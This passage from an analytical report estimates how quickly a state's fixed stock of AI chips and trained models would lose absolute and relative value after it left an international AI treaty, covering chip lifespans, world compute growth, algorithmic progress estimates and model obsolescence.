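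Resale prices can also be a poor guide to how much work a chip can do. In December 2025 an A100 rented for about $1.35 an hour, so two months' rent would have bought a used one at the March 2026 price. The rent also covers the server, the building and the electricity, and the rented chip may have had more memory than the one on eBay. But a chip whose rent can cover its resale price in a few months is clearly still useful.

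Cao and colleagues' own cluster demonstrates this more directly. It cost $32,000 in 2024 and would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026, including the other parts. Its 128 V100s add up to about 16 H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's rating of 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second for each chip. That is right at the MIRI draft's limit for undeclared clusters, and the same capacity in H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. The old chips have less memory and slower connections, so they would not match the H100s on every task, but the difference in capability is much smaller than the difference in price.

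### Why a state can ignore the market

The best argument for a short market life is that a data centre has a fixed supply of power, and each new generation of chips does more work per watt. At some point, the owner can earn so much more by giving the power to new chips that the old ones are not worth running, even if they still work and cost nothing. Kshirsagar made this argument in late 2025 in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. He argued that H100 and A100 rents had already fallen close to running costs, and that the arrival of Blackwell would make H100s in power-limited data centres untenable at any price.

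Rents have risen since then, contrary to his forecast, at least so far. While new chips are scarce, owners can't easily replace old ones. The mechanism could still take effect once supply catches up with demand. Cao and colleagues found that their old GPUs used much more energy per unit of output than current ones, and concluded that running them was economical only where electricity was cheap.

The argument holds only if better chips are available to replace the old ones. A withdrawing state that cannot buy or make new chips has no better use within its AI programme for the power its old chips use, and retiring them would leave it with fewer chips. A modern data-centre GPU draws 700 watts or more, according to Shilov, so a million of them would need at least 700 megawatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a year would cost about $600 million, not counting cooling and the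 rest of the servers. That is a lot for a company with cheaper alternatives, but a government that considered the programme vital to its security could well afford it.

A state short of power might still switch off some of its chips. The formula for d counts those chips as lost, but the state could run them again if it built a power station. A clause that relied on the chips being too expensive to run could therefore fail when the state decided they were worth the cost.

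### When leading developers move on

Market life covers every kind of customer, including those who only want to run small models cheaply. To find out how long a chip remains good enough for the most demanding work, the research group Epoch AI looked at which chips developers used for frontier models, defined as the ten largest by training computation when they came out. For each chip design, it measured the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model that used it. It excluded designs that developers had used for a frontier model in the previous seven months, because they might well be used again. Among recent designs, 95 percent of the gaps between consecutive frontier models on the same chip were seven months or less.

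The five remaining designs, starting with the V100, had a median frontier lifespan of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Seven earlier designs had a median of 2.6 years. Epoch AI puts more weight on the newer group because large-scale industrial training began with the V100. Developers trained an average of more than nine frontier models on each newer design, compared with about two on each earlier one.

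The sample is only five designs, and the measure has errors in both directions. Developers often publish a model weeks or months after training it, which makes the lifespans slightly too long. Epoch AI did not know which chips nine of the frontier models used, so some lifespans could be too short. Leaving out designs still in use probably also biases the median downwards, since a chip still in use after four years is not counted until developers stop using it.

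The bigger problem is applying the figure to a withdrawing state. Companies that kept training frontier models on a four-year-old design could buy more of the same chip as training runs grew. The state in the running example has a fixed stock, so it would probably drop out of the top ten sooner. But companies also stop using a chip because a newer one is cheaper to train on. The state would have no newer chip, so it would keep using the old ones to train models that were behind the frontier but might still be dangerous. In Epoch AI's wider set of notable models, one design was still in use 6.5 years after its release.

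### Choosing the right lifetime for each measure

For absolute value, the relevant lifetime is how long the chips physically work. The state's effective compute changes at a rate of a − d, where a is the rate of algorithmic progress and d is the rate at which chips fail. With d between 0.01 and 0.09, algorithmic progress of even 10 percent a year would more than make up for the failed chips. Estimating d from resale prices would greatly overstate the loss. The V100 lost half its price in three and a half years, which suggests a d of about 0.2. At that rate, the state would have 37 percent of its chips' capacity after five years, compared with 82 percent if d were 0.04.

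Physical life is also the right choice for the state's share of world computing capacity. That share falls at a rate of d + g, and g already includes the newer, better chips that are the main reason old ones lose market value. If drafters used market, accounting or frontier life to set d, they would count those newer chips twice and make the survival period too short.

The frontier lifespan is useful only as a check on estimates of the state's lag behind the frontier. If the lag formula implied that a state could keep up with the leaders for ten years on a fixed stock of chips, the median frontier lifespan of 3.9 years would be a good reason to doubt the formula's inputs. Rents and resale prices are more useful for judging commercial advantage, such as the money the state could earn by selling AI services from its old data centres, which would have been substantial in 2026.

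A chip's age at exit affects all of these except d when d is constant, since a constant rate of loss is the same for new chips and old ones. If failures rise with age, as they did on Titan, the share of chips that survive for T years after exit depends on their age A when the state leaves:

share surviving = S(A + T) / S(A)

S(x) is the proportion of chips that last at least x years. If a state's chips average five years old when it withdraws, they are near the end of the period for which good evidence exists, and the stock might shrink faster than the constant rate implies.

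A chip's lifespan in frontier training is counted from the release of its design, regardless of when a state buys the chip or leaves the treaty. If a state leaves with a one-year-old design, the median lifespan implies almost three more years at the frontier, compared with less than one for a three-year-old design. The effect of age is sharper in prices. On the fitted curve, a two-year-old V100 would lose 78 percent of its price over the next three years, while a five-year-old one would lose 97 percent.

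The same survival period could therefore be too long for one state and too short for another, even if both withdrew on the same day with the same number of H100-equivalents. If an agreement had restricted chip production for years beforehand, every state's chips would probably be old, including those of the departing state.

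## How fast new hardware outgrows an old stock

Even if none of the withdrawing state's million chips ever failed, the stock would lose relative value as other countries bought newer ones. New chips deliver more computation per dollar and per watt each year, and the world also buys more chips in total. Most of the public estimates of these trends come from Epoch AI, which works from company accounts, customs records and satellite images. A flaw in its methods would therefore affect almost every figure for g, the growth rate of the world's stock.

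### Computation per dollar and per watt

Epoch AI divided the computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, computing power per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At the central rate, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years.

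The improvement was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. The long-run rate also appears to be about 49 percent a year. The GB300, which Nvidia began selling in 2025, does about 37 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016.

This trend determines how much a rival would have to pay to match the old stock. A million H100s would have cost about $26 billion in 2025. GB300s with the same total arithmetic speed would have cost about $11 billion, not counting servers and buildings.

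Estimates of how fast energy efficiency improves are rougher, ranging from 29 to 40 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (October 2024) gives a doubling time of two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, repeats the 40 percent figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29 percent a year. It also puts Nvidia's B200 of 2024 at about three times the computation per watt of the A100 of 2020, or 32 percent a year.

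Drafters should not add either trend to g, which already includes better chips.

### Growth in sales and growth in the stock

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Its January estimate was a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That estimate included 2023, when sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the slowdown was not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, appears in the sales figures.

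Both estimates describe sales, whereas g describes the installed stock. If sales grow at a constant rate r, and the world loses chips at rate d, the stock gains the new sales each year and loses a fraction d of itself. After several years of steady growth it settles at:

stock = yearly sales / (r + d)

Since r and d are constant, the stock grows at the same rate as sales. Failures make the stock smaller but do not change its growth rate, so g = r = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92.

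Real sales have been less steady than that. After the surge of 2023, the stock was still small relative to current sales, so it should grow slightly faster than sales for a year or two. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about 3.9 million H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2025. If sales kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, buyers would receive about 36 million more during 2026, and the stock would rise from about 20 million to about 55 million, a factor of 2.7.

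As a direct check on the stock, an older Epoch AI series shows that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019. That is 0.83 in log points, compared with 1.19 in the January estimate for all makers. A reasonable working value for the growth rate g is 0.92, with a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

With d at 0.04, the state's share of world capacity falls by 0.96 log points a year and halves about every nine months. Almost all of this decline comes from g, so moving d from the bottom to the top of its range (0.01 to 0.09) changes the halving time by less than a month.

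### The starting share

In the running example, the state's million H100-equivalents made up 5 percent of the world's stock at exit. That share matches the latest published total, from Epoch AI, of 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by chip companies by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were probably running by then, according to an Epoch AI estimate that assumes three months between sale and operation, so the state's share of working chips would have been closer to 6 percent.

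The example therefore describes a state that left at the end of 2025. If it left a year later with the same million chips, its starting share would be just under 2 percent, and its survival period could be about a year shorter and still end at the same harmless share. Drafters who write a number of chips into a treaty should expect that number to be a much smaller share by the time any state leaves.

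The total is uncertain. Most estimates for individual chips in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and the database leaves out smaller manufacturers. But an error of that size in the total would change the survival period by only about five months, because the share falls so fast.

A million H100-equivalents is a lot for one state, though several companies had about as many at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million and Meta's main AI laboratory about a million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Among countries, the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If China left with its whole stock, about two million at the end of 2025, its share would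 take roughly nine months longer than the example state's to fall to the same level.

The formula would not work for the United States. It assumes the rest of the world keeps growing at g after the state stops buying, and American purchases account for most of g.

### Running agents takes more than arithmetic

H100-equivalents measure only operations per second, which suits training better than running a finished model. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips also have faster memory and better links to each other, and agents depend heavily on both.

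Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows why with a worked example. A language model first reads its input, which the chips can process all at once, so arithmetic speed limits this step. It then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips have to read the model's weights from memory again for each token. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so each pass through the weights takes about 0.9 milliseconds, even if the arithmetic is instant.

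The rack can serve many users with a single pass through the weights, but it must also fetch a separate record of each user's earlier text. Agents working on long tasks build up long records, and fetching them takes a growing share of the time. The links matter because a model this large runs across many chips, which must exchange results as it runs.

An old stock would therefore fall behind faster at running agents than its share of operations suggests, though how much faster is unclear. Growth of 4.6 times a year is 1.53 log points, but that figure covers only one year. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that memory bandwidth was growing 4.1 times a year and computing capacity 3.4 times, and its model put growth in the world's capacity to run a fixed AI model at 3.4 times a year. The 0.92 figure is probably too low for a state that might use its chips to run thousands of hacking agents, but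 arithmetic capacity remains the better guide for one that might train a new model.

### The largest single site

A state's total also overstates what it can train if its chips are scattered. Frontier training needs a lot of capacity at one site, or at several sites with very fast connections between them. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the capacity of the largest AI data centre had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. When Epoch AI varied its data within plausible errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

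The largest site in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. That one site had more computing capacity than the whole state in the example. If the state had kept all its chips at one site, that site would have been the largest in the world as recently as May 2026. If it had spread them evenly over ten sites, each would only have matched the largest site of September 2024.

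The table applies 0.69/(d + g) to each measure, with d at 0.04 and the measure's own growth rate in place of g.

| What others have more of | Growth per year | Log points | Time for a fixed stock to lose half its relative position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations per second | 2.5× | 0.92 | 9 months |
| Capacity at the largest site | 3.3× | 1.19 | 7 months |
| Capacity for running agents (one year only) | 4.6× | 1.53 | 5 months |

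The size of the largest data centre grows in jumps. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when projects of about 3.5 million H100-equivalents near completion. A state that withdrew in late 2026 with one very large site might therefore stay near the top for a year and then fall behind quickly. The largest data centre may not be the largest training cluster, because an owner can split a site between tasks or connect several sites. So far, developers have connected separate campuses only for training below the frontier.

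### If the state adds chips

All these rates assume that the withdrawing state adds no chips. If new supplies increase its stock at rate c, its share falls at d + g − c. If the state doubled its stock every year, its share would halve in about two and a half years instead of nine months. If its stock grew as fast as the world's, its share would not fall.

China's experience under American export controls suggests that keeping c at zero is hard. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. Epoch AI also found that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

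Smuggling on that scale would delay the decline in the example state's share by only about six months if it added 660,000 H100-equivalents once, or about a year if it added 1.6 million. Domestic production is more serious, because a factory can keep adding chips and expand its output. Even the single batch of 660,000, though, would increase the state's absolute training capacity by two-thirds.

A state could also rent chips abroad. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates leave out foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers, and a treaty that counted only chips on a state's own territory would likewise miss those it rents elsewhere.

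### What could slow the growth

Growth of 2.5 times a year is too fast to last for decades. A factor of about 1.5 comes from chips that deliver more computing per dollar, so spending has to grow about 1.7 times a year to supply the rest. This roughly matches Epoch AI's sales data, in which spending on the chips it tracks rose 56 percent, from $39 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $60 billion a year later.

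**Finance** is already under some strain. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking had reached 1.4 percent of US GDP, double its earlier share. If it kept growing by a factor of 1.7 a year, it would pass 10 percent of today's GDP within four years, which seems unlikely unless AI were by then adding a great deal to the economy. But in August, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

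Power supply also has to grow quickly, because more efficient chips offset only part of the increase in computing. With chips becoming 40 percent more efficient each year, multiplying computing capacity by 2.5 annually requires 1.8 times as much electricity each year. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres had tens of gigawatts of power capacity by late 2025, comparable to New York state's peak demand. Five more years of growth at this pace would require about 18 times as much power.

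Chip manufacturing depends on very few companies. TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies produce most of the fast memory. Epoch AI found that the tightest constraints in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. A war or blockade around Taiwan could cut g sharply for most of the world. A state might also decide to leave a treaty during such a crisis, so drafters should not assume g will be normal when the survival period begins.

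These limits would take time to slow the stock's growth. If spending stopped growing tomorrow, g would eventually settle at about 0.40 from improvements in price-performance alone. But a year's sales are now nearly as large as everything installed before, so the stock would still double in the first year. Large data centres also take about two years to build, and companies have already started building many of those due to open by 2028.

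A g of 0.92 is therefore a fair assumption for two or three years after an exit in 2026, and increasingly doubtful after that. Over 20 years, it would multiply the world's stock about 90 million times and its electricity use about 100,000 times, even if chips became 40 percent more efficient each year.

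## What better algorithms do to old chips

Better algorithms have much the same effect as extra chips, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes, so a withdrawing state can get more out of the chips it already has. The rate of algorithmic progress is probably the most disputed number in the calculation. Published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, and they usually include gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

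### How researchers measure it

Researchers have to infer algorithmic progress because they cannot observe it directly. They collect models with known training computation, test scores and release dates, and work out how much of the improvement in scores did not come from extra computation.

The simplest method is to pick a score and find each model that reached it with less computation than any earlier model. Fitting a line to those models' computation against their release dates gives the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach that score.

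The alternative is to fit an equation to all the models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single capability scale, because most benchmarks soon become too easy to tell the best models apart. They then assumed that:

C = k · ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training computation, k is how much capability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

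The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The two older Llama families imply yearly factors of 4 and 5, and the newest implies 20. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50, and the low end would mean almost no progress.

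### The estimates

The usual starting point is a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the computation needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year, which most people round to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study for its range of 2- to 6-fold a year.

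The 2024 paper measured only pre-training, the main round of training before post-training. Its data also stop before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho has since reported, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), that updated data widen the interval to 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

**Running costs** have fallen at a similar rate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them between April 2024 and late 2025. For a test of graduate-level science, the data included 138 prices for 93 models. At a fixed score, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models that gave the best value. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the paper used only models with openly available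 weights, where competition keeps prices close to costs, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was a factor of about 3 a year. Rates varied widely around the average, from a factor of 1.7 a year for the lowest-scoring group of models to 31 for the highest.

The highest well-known estimate comes from Aaron Scher, who led the writing of the MIRI draft agreement. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he fitted a trend line to the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 at each capability level. On the median line, the training compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted by his judgement of each line's reliability gave a factor of about 60. He forecast a lower factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

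A few inefficient models explain only part of this high figure. Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 used a great deal of computation for what they could do, which makes the models that later matched them look very efficient by comparison. When Scher reran the analysis without either model, the weighted average dropped to 44 times a year but the median stayed at 16.

The lines are still very noisy. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, points out that this pair would imply a gain of 5^12, or 244 million times, a year. The method also gives newer models full credit for long reasoning, which uses extra computation every time the model runs.

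A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba makes fast algorithmic progress more believable. Scher found that Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, though it used about a tenth of the training computation. The newer model took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is under the MIRI draft's limit.

Estimates from 2026 have not settled the matter. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separated gains that all developers shared from gains particular to one developer or model. The shared gains cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.5 between their earliest and latest periods, or roughly 3.5 times a year.

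Ho's own best guess in February 2026 was 10 times a year including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. In September, Patel and Han (2026) reported a much lower figure in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public datasets from several years between 2019 and 2025. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.57 a year.

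| Source | What the estimate covers | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 paper | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, leading models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running open models, net of hardware | about 3× | 1.5× to 6.8× on the science test |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing level | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× for the forecast of 20× |
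| Mertens and colleagues | Gains all developers shared | about 3.5× | not given |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, small models | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, pools four estimates of algorithmic progress into a rate of 0.92 log points a year, or a factor of 2.5, with a range of 0.42 to 2.02 log points. The fall in running costs gets half the weight. The weights are a judgement, and one of the four estimates is only 0.09, a tenth of the next lowest.

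### Why the figures disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between catch-up progress and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the rate at which matching an existing model comes to require less computation, while frontier progress is the extent to which better methods help the leaders do something new. Catching up is usually easier, because the leader may have used more resources than necessary to get there first, and everyone else now knows the goal is achievable.

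Mertens and colleagues found both patterns in the same data. Differences in computation explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. The computation that major developers needed for a modest score fell 50-fold over the period, or nearly 8,000-fold counting small developers. For a survival clause, catch-up progress determines when an old stock of chips can reproduce a dangerous ability, while frontier progress has more to do with how far the state falls behind.

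Followers can also use **distillation**, which means training a small model on a larger model's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it learned from and took about 3 percent as much computation to train. That makes the small model look about thirty times more efficient, but only because the comparison leaves out the computation used to train the large one. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, whereas Scher included them because real followers would use them. Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is also the main reason models have become cheaper to run.

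Better data may account for more of the progress than better algorithms do, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, although he saw signs that algorithms had begun to contribute more. In Patel and Han's experiment, six years of improvements in data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, while improvements in models cut it by a factor of 3.7. They caution that careful filtering helps small models most, and that most of their datasets were selected from the same archive of web pages, which developers can refine only so far.

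### Gains that appear only at large scale

For a fixed stock of chips, the most important disagreement is about scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computation. They also tested smaller changes, such as better optimisers and activation functions. Combined, all the changes they tested made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

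The 2024 paper implied a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for about 3,360 times at the scale of notable models in 2023, but only around 20 times at 10^16 FLOP. They attributed 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and a 2022 correction to how developers split computation between model size and the amount of data.

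Byrnes illustrates this by supposing that developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the scale of training until 2025. If the transformer's advantage were ten times larger at 2025 scales, the usual method would show an extra tenfold gain in algorithms over those seven years, even though nobody had improved an algorithm. He estimates that core algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, excluding the transformer itself and the 2022 correction.

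If he is right, a state would stop getting part of the measured progress once its training runs stopped growing, so a threefold gain every year is too much to expect from a fixed stock of chips.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, and the large gains come from extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. Ho also notes that capabilities improved between early 2025 and early 2026 without much growth in training computation. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

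### Sixteen chips

A small cluster shows what these rates mean in practice. After handing over the rest of its chips, a state could still have sixteen H100s, the MIRI draft's limit for undeclared clusters. At 40 percent of their rated speed, they perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second:

16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15

The sixteen chips would therefore take five years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft's upper limit. If the computation needed for the same result falls threefold each year, then after two years it will have fallen ninefold, to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and the same chips could finish in under seven months.

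| Fall in computation per year | Needed after two years (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 4.1 × 10^23 | 2 years |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^23 | 6.7 months |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10^22 | 18 days |
| 20× | 2.5 × 10^21 | 5 days |

If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, then within two years developers could match a run that the draft prohibits today with one at the bottom of the range that needs approval. The draft's thresholds would have to fall to keep up. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), limits on computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

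The state would also finish sooner by waiting than by starting at once. If it waits t years, it finishes t + 5 · exp(−at) years after leaving. That total is smallest when the training run itself takes 1/a years. With threefold annual gains, the best plan is to wait about 19 months and then train for 11, which produces the model two and a half years after exit instead of five. A clause that banned training for the first 19 months would therefore not delay the model.

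The fact that some algorithmic gains depend on scale offers limited protection against a cluster of sixteen H100s. The cluster could perform the 10^16 FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues found slow progress in less than two seconds, and the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP of their 2023 reference point in 24 days. It is large by the standards of these experiments and can already use most of the methods whose benefits grew with scale.

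Future methods could help only at large scale. Ho suggests that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, though it became very important at the scale of GPT-4. If the next such method helps only above 10^26 FLOP, a state with a million chips could use it but one with sixteen could not. Drafters could reasonably assume slower progress for a small remnant of chips than for a large stock, but nobody has measured how much slower.

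### Published and secret methods

So far the example assumes that the state gets every improvement. It would certainly get the published ones. Patel and Han's figure of 1.57 times a year is useful here because they used only recipes and data that anyone can download. The figure is probably low, since their largest training runs used just 10^19 FLOP, and they left out synthetic data, new data from human experts and all post-training.

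Using such methods, a public project called nanochat matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, at a cost of $73. OpenAI's original run in 2019 took a week on 32 Google chips and cost about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuning and 8 from better data, though he calls this only a rough check. By that breakdown, the gain excluding cheaper hardware is a hundredfold in seven years, or 1.9 times a year.

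Secret methods are harder to judge. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some companies can match small developers' scores with up to 61 times less computation, at least for smaller models. Efficiency varied almost as much among models from the same company, with a 41-fold gap between the most and least efficient tenths, so even a company with good methods does not apply them reliably. A state that has a leading laboratory when it withdraws keeps that laboratory's secrets, but it has no sure way to get the methods that rival laboratories develop later.

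*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) acknowledges that smaller developers could progress substantially more slowly if the best methods remain proprietary. It adds that they would still catch up in the long run, as long as some progress is still shared.

The state could make discoveries of its own, and its chances would depend on how many chips it had left. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at large scale, so researchers need a lot of computation to find out which are worth using. A state with a million chips could run those tests. Its engineers could also keep tuning software for the same chips, while companies have to start again with each new generation. But the gains from tuning are limited, since a cluster running at 40 percent of its rated speed can improve by a factor of 2.5 at most.

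Distillation depends on access to a better model. The state could distil the frontier model it left with, which would let it get that model's abilities with much less compute. To go beyond those abilities, it would need to query other countries' newer models or download open ones. If it can, progress could approach Scher's catch-up rates, and a clause's assumption of threefold gains would be far too low.

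### A value for a

A reasonable working value for a is 1.1 log points a year (a threefold gain), with a range of 0.45 to 2.3. The central value is close to the 2024 estimate, the rate at which running costs fell and the rate of shared progress in 2022–2025. The bottom of the range is the gain from public recipes and data on small models, and the top is Ho's best guess of 10 times a year. For a state that can freely train on the output of leading foreign models, it would be safer to assume 3.0, or 20 times a year.

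Every value in the range is far above d, the rate at which chips fail, so the state's absolute ability grows. With d at 0.04, a million chips could do after two years what 8.3 million could have done at exit. The figure is 2.3 million at the bottom of the range and 92 million at the top.

At the central values, the state falls less than six months further behind the frontier each year. If it had only public methods while everyone else improved at the full rate, its share of the world's effective compute would halve about every five months instead of every nine. Public methods would still make its own chips about 50 percent more capable each year.

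## How fast trained models and know-how lose value

Better algorithms make old chips more useful, but they don't improve a model the state has already trained. Because weights don't wear out, the model can do in 2046 whatever it could do in 2026. It loses value only as other people get better models.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures this obsolescence in a market where software developers buy access to models, and finds that a new frontier model loses half its share of revenue in about 12 weeks. Know-how loses value much more slowly, with a half-life of a year or more.

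### Twelve weeks to lose half the market

The data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from almost every major developer. Buyers can switch models by changing one piece of text in their code. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed its weekly sales from 437 archived copies of its web pages and, for the last 22 weeks, from the site's own data feed. Their dataset covers 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. Over that time, weekly traffic grew from 12 billion tokens to 164 trillion.

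A model version is a fixed set of weights with a release date. The old version usually stays on sale under a dated name after an update, so researchers can track its sales as it ages. Zhang and colleagues calculated each version's share of revenue by multiplying its weekly tokens by its posted prices and dividing by the revenue of all paid versions. They measured the decline in this share from the fourth week after launch, because buyers take a few weeks to adopt a new model.

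Sixty-two versions counted as frontier models, meaning they ranked in the top tenth for capability among all models on sale when they were released. The median frontier model lost half its share in 12 weeks and three quarters in 20, and had about 4 percent left after a year.

A model's market share falls by about 3.2 log points a year, with a range of 2.4 to 3.6 depending on the method. The low estimate covers only versions still on sale after a year, so it leaves out those that developers withdrew sooner. At the central rate, a model loses market share more than three times as fast as a fixed stock of chips loses its share of the world's computing capacity.

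### Who takes the lost share

Price cuts explain almost none of the decline, because developers rarely change a version's price after launch. To work out what does explain it, Zhang and colleagues used a standard model of consumer choice, in which a version's share depends on its own appeal, δ, and on the combined appeal of everything on offer, D:

change in ln(share) = change in δ − change in ln(D)

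D cannot be observed directly. The estimate relies on versions that were at least 26 weeks old and had not changed price, and assumes that their appeal stayed constant. If their combined share falls by 5 percent in a week, the market as a whole must have become about 5 percent more attractive. The sales figures then show which versions gained.

The 28 frontier model versions still on sale after a year had lost 91 percent of their share of tokens. In the main estimate, newer versions from rival developers accounted for 84 percent of the loss, and newer versions from the same developer for 14 percent. In a variant that let buyers favour the company they already used, rivals accounted for 79 percent and the developer's own newer versions for about a third.

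The estimate of how much of the loss is due to rivals is imprecise. Because it rests on only 28 versions, its 95 percent interval runs from 63 to 112 percent (it can exceed 100 because other changes may offset part of the loss). If the versions used as a yardstick must be at least a year old, the estimate drops to 53 percent, though no versions that old existed in the first year of data. A simple before-and-after comparison doesn't help, because new rivals arrive too often. Versions lost about as much share in the rare four-week periods without a comparable release as they did after one.

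There is better support for the idea that rivals' progress sets the pace. In the same model of choice, a version's share should decay at this rate:

decay = θ · (1 − s) · v

Here θ is how strongly buyers respond to capability, s is the version's own share, and v is how much rivals improve each year. Zhang and colleagues estimated θ at 2.74 per standard deviation of capability among the models on sale, and v at 1.03 standard deviations a year. With an average s of 1.6 percent, the formula gives 2.78 log points a year. In the sales accounts, which use neither θ nor v, the loss to other products is 2.56 log points a year.

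The high value of θ also explains why shares fall so quickly. A lead of one standard deviation, or about a year of progress, multiplies a version's share by about 15, so a model only a year behind can lose nearly all its market share. The decay rate depends on how fast competitors improve. If every developer of closed models stopped improving them, each would still lose about 0.53 log points a year to open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), as long as the open-weight models kept improving.

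### Measuring know-how separately

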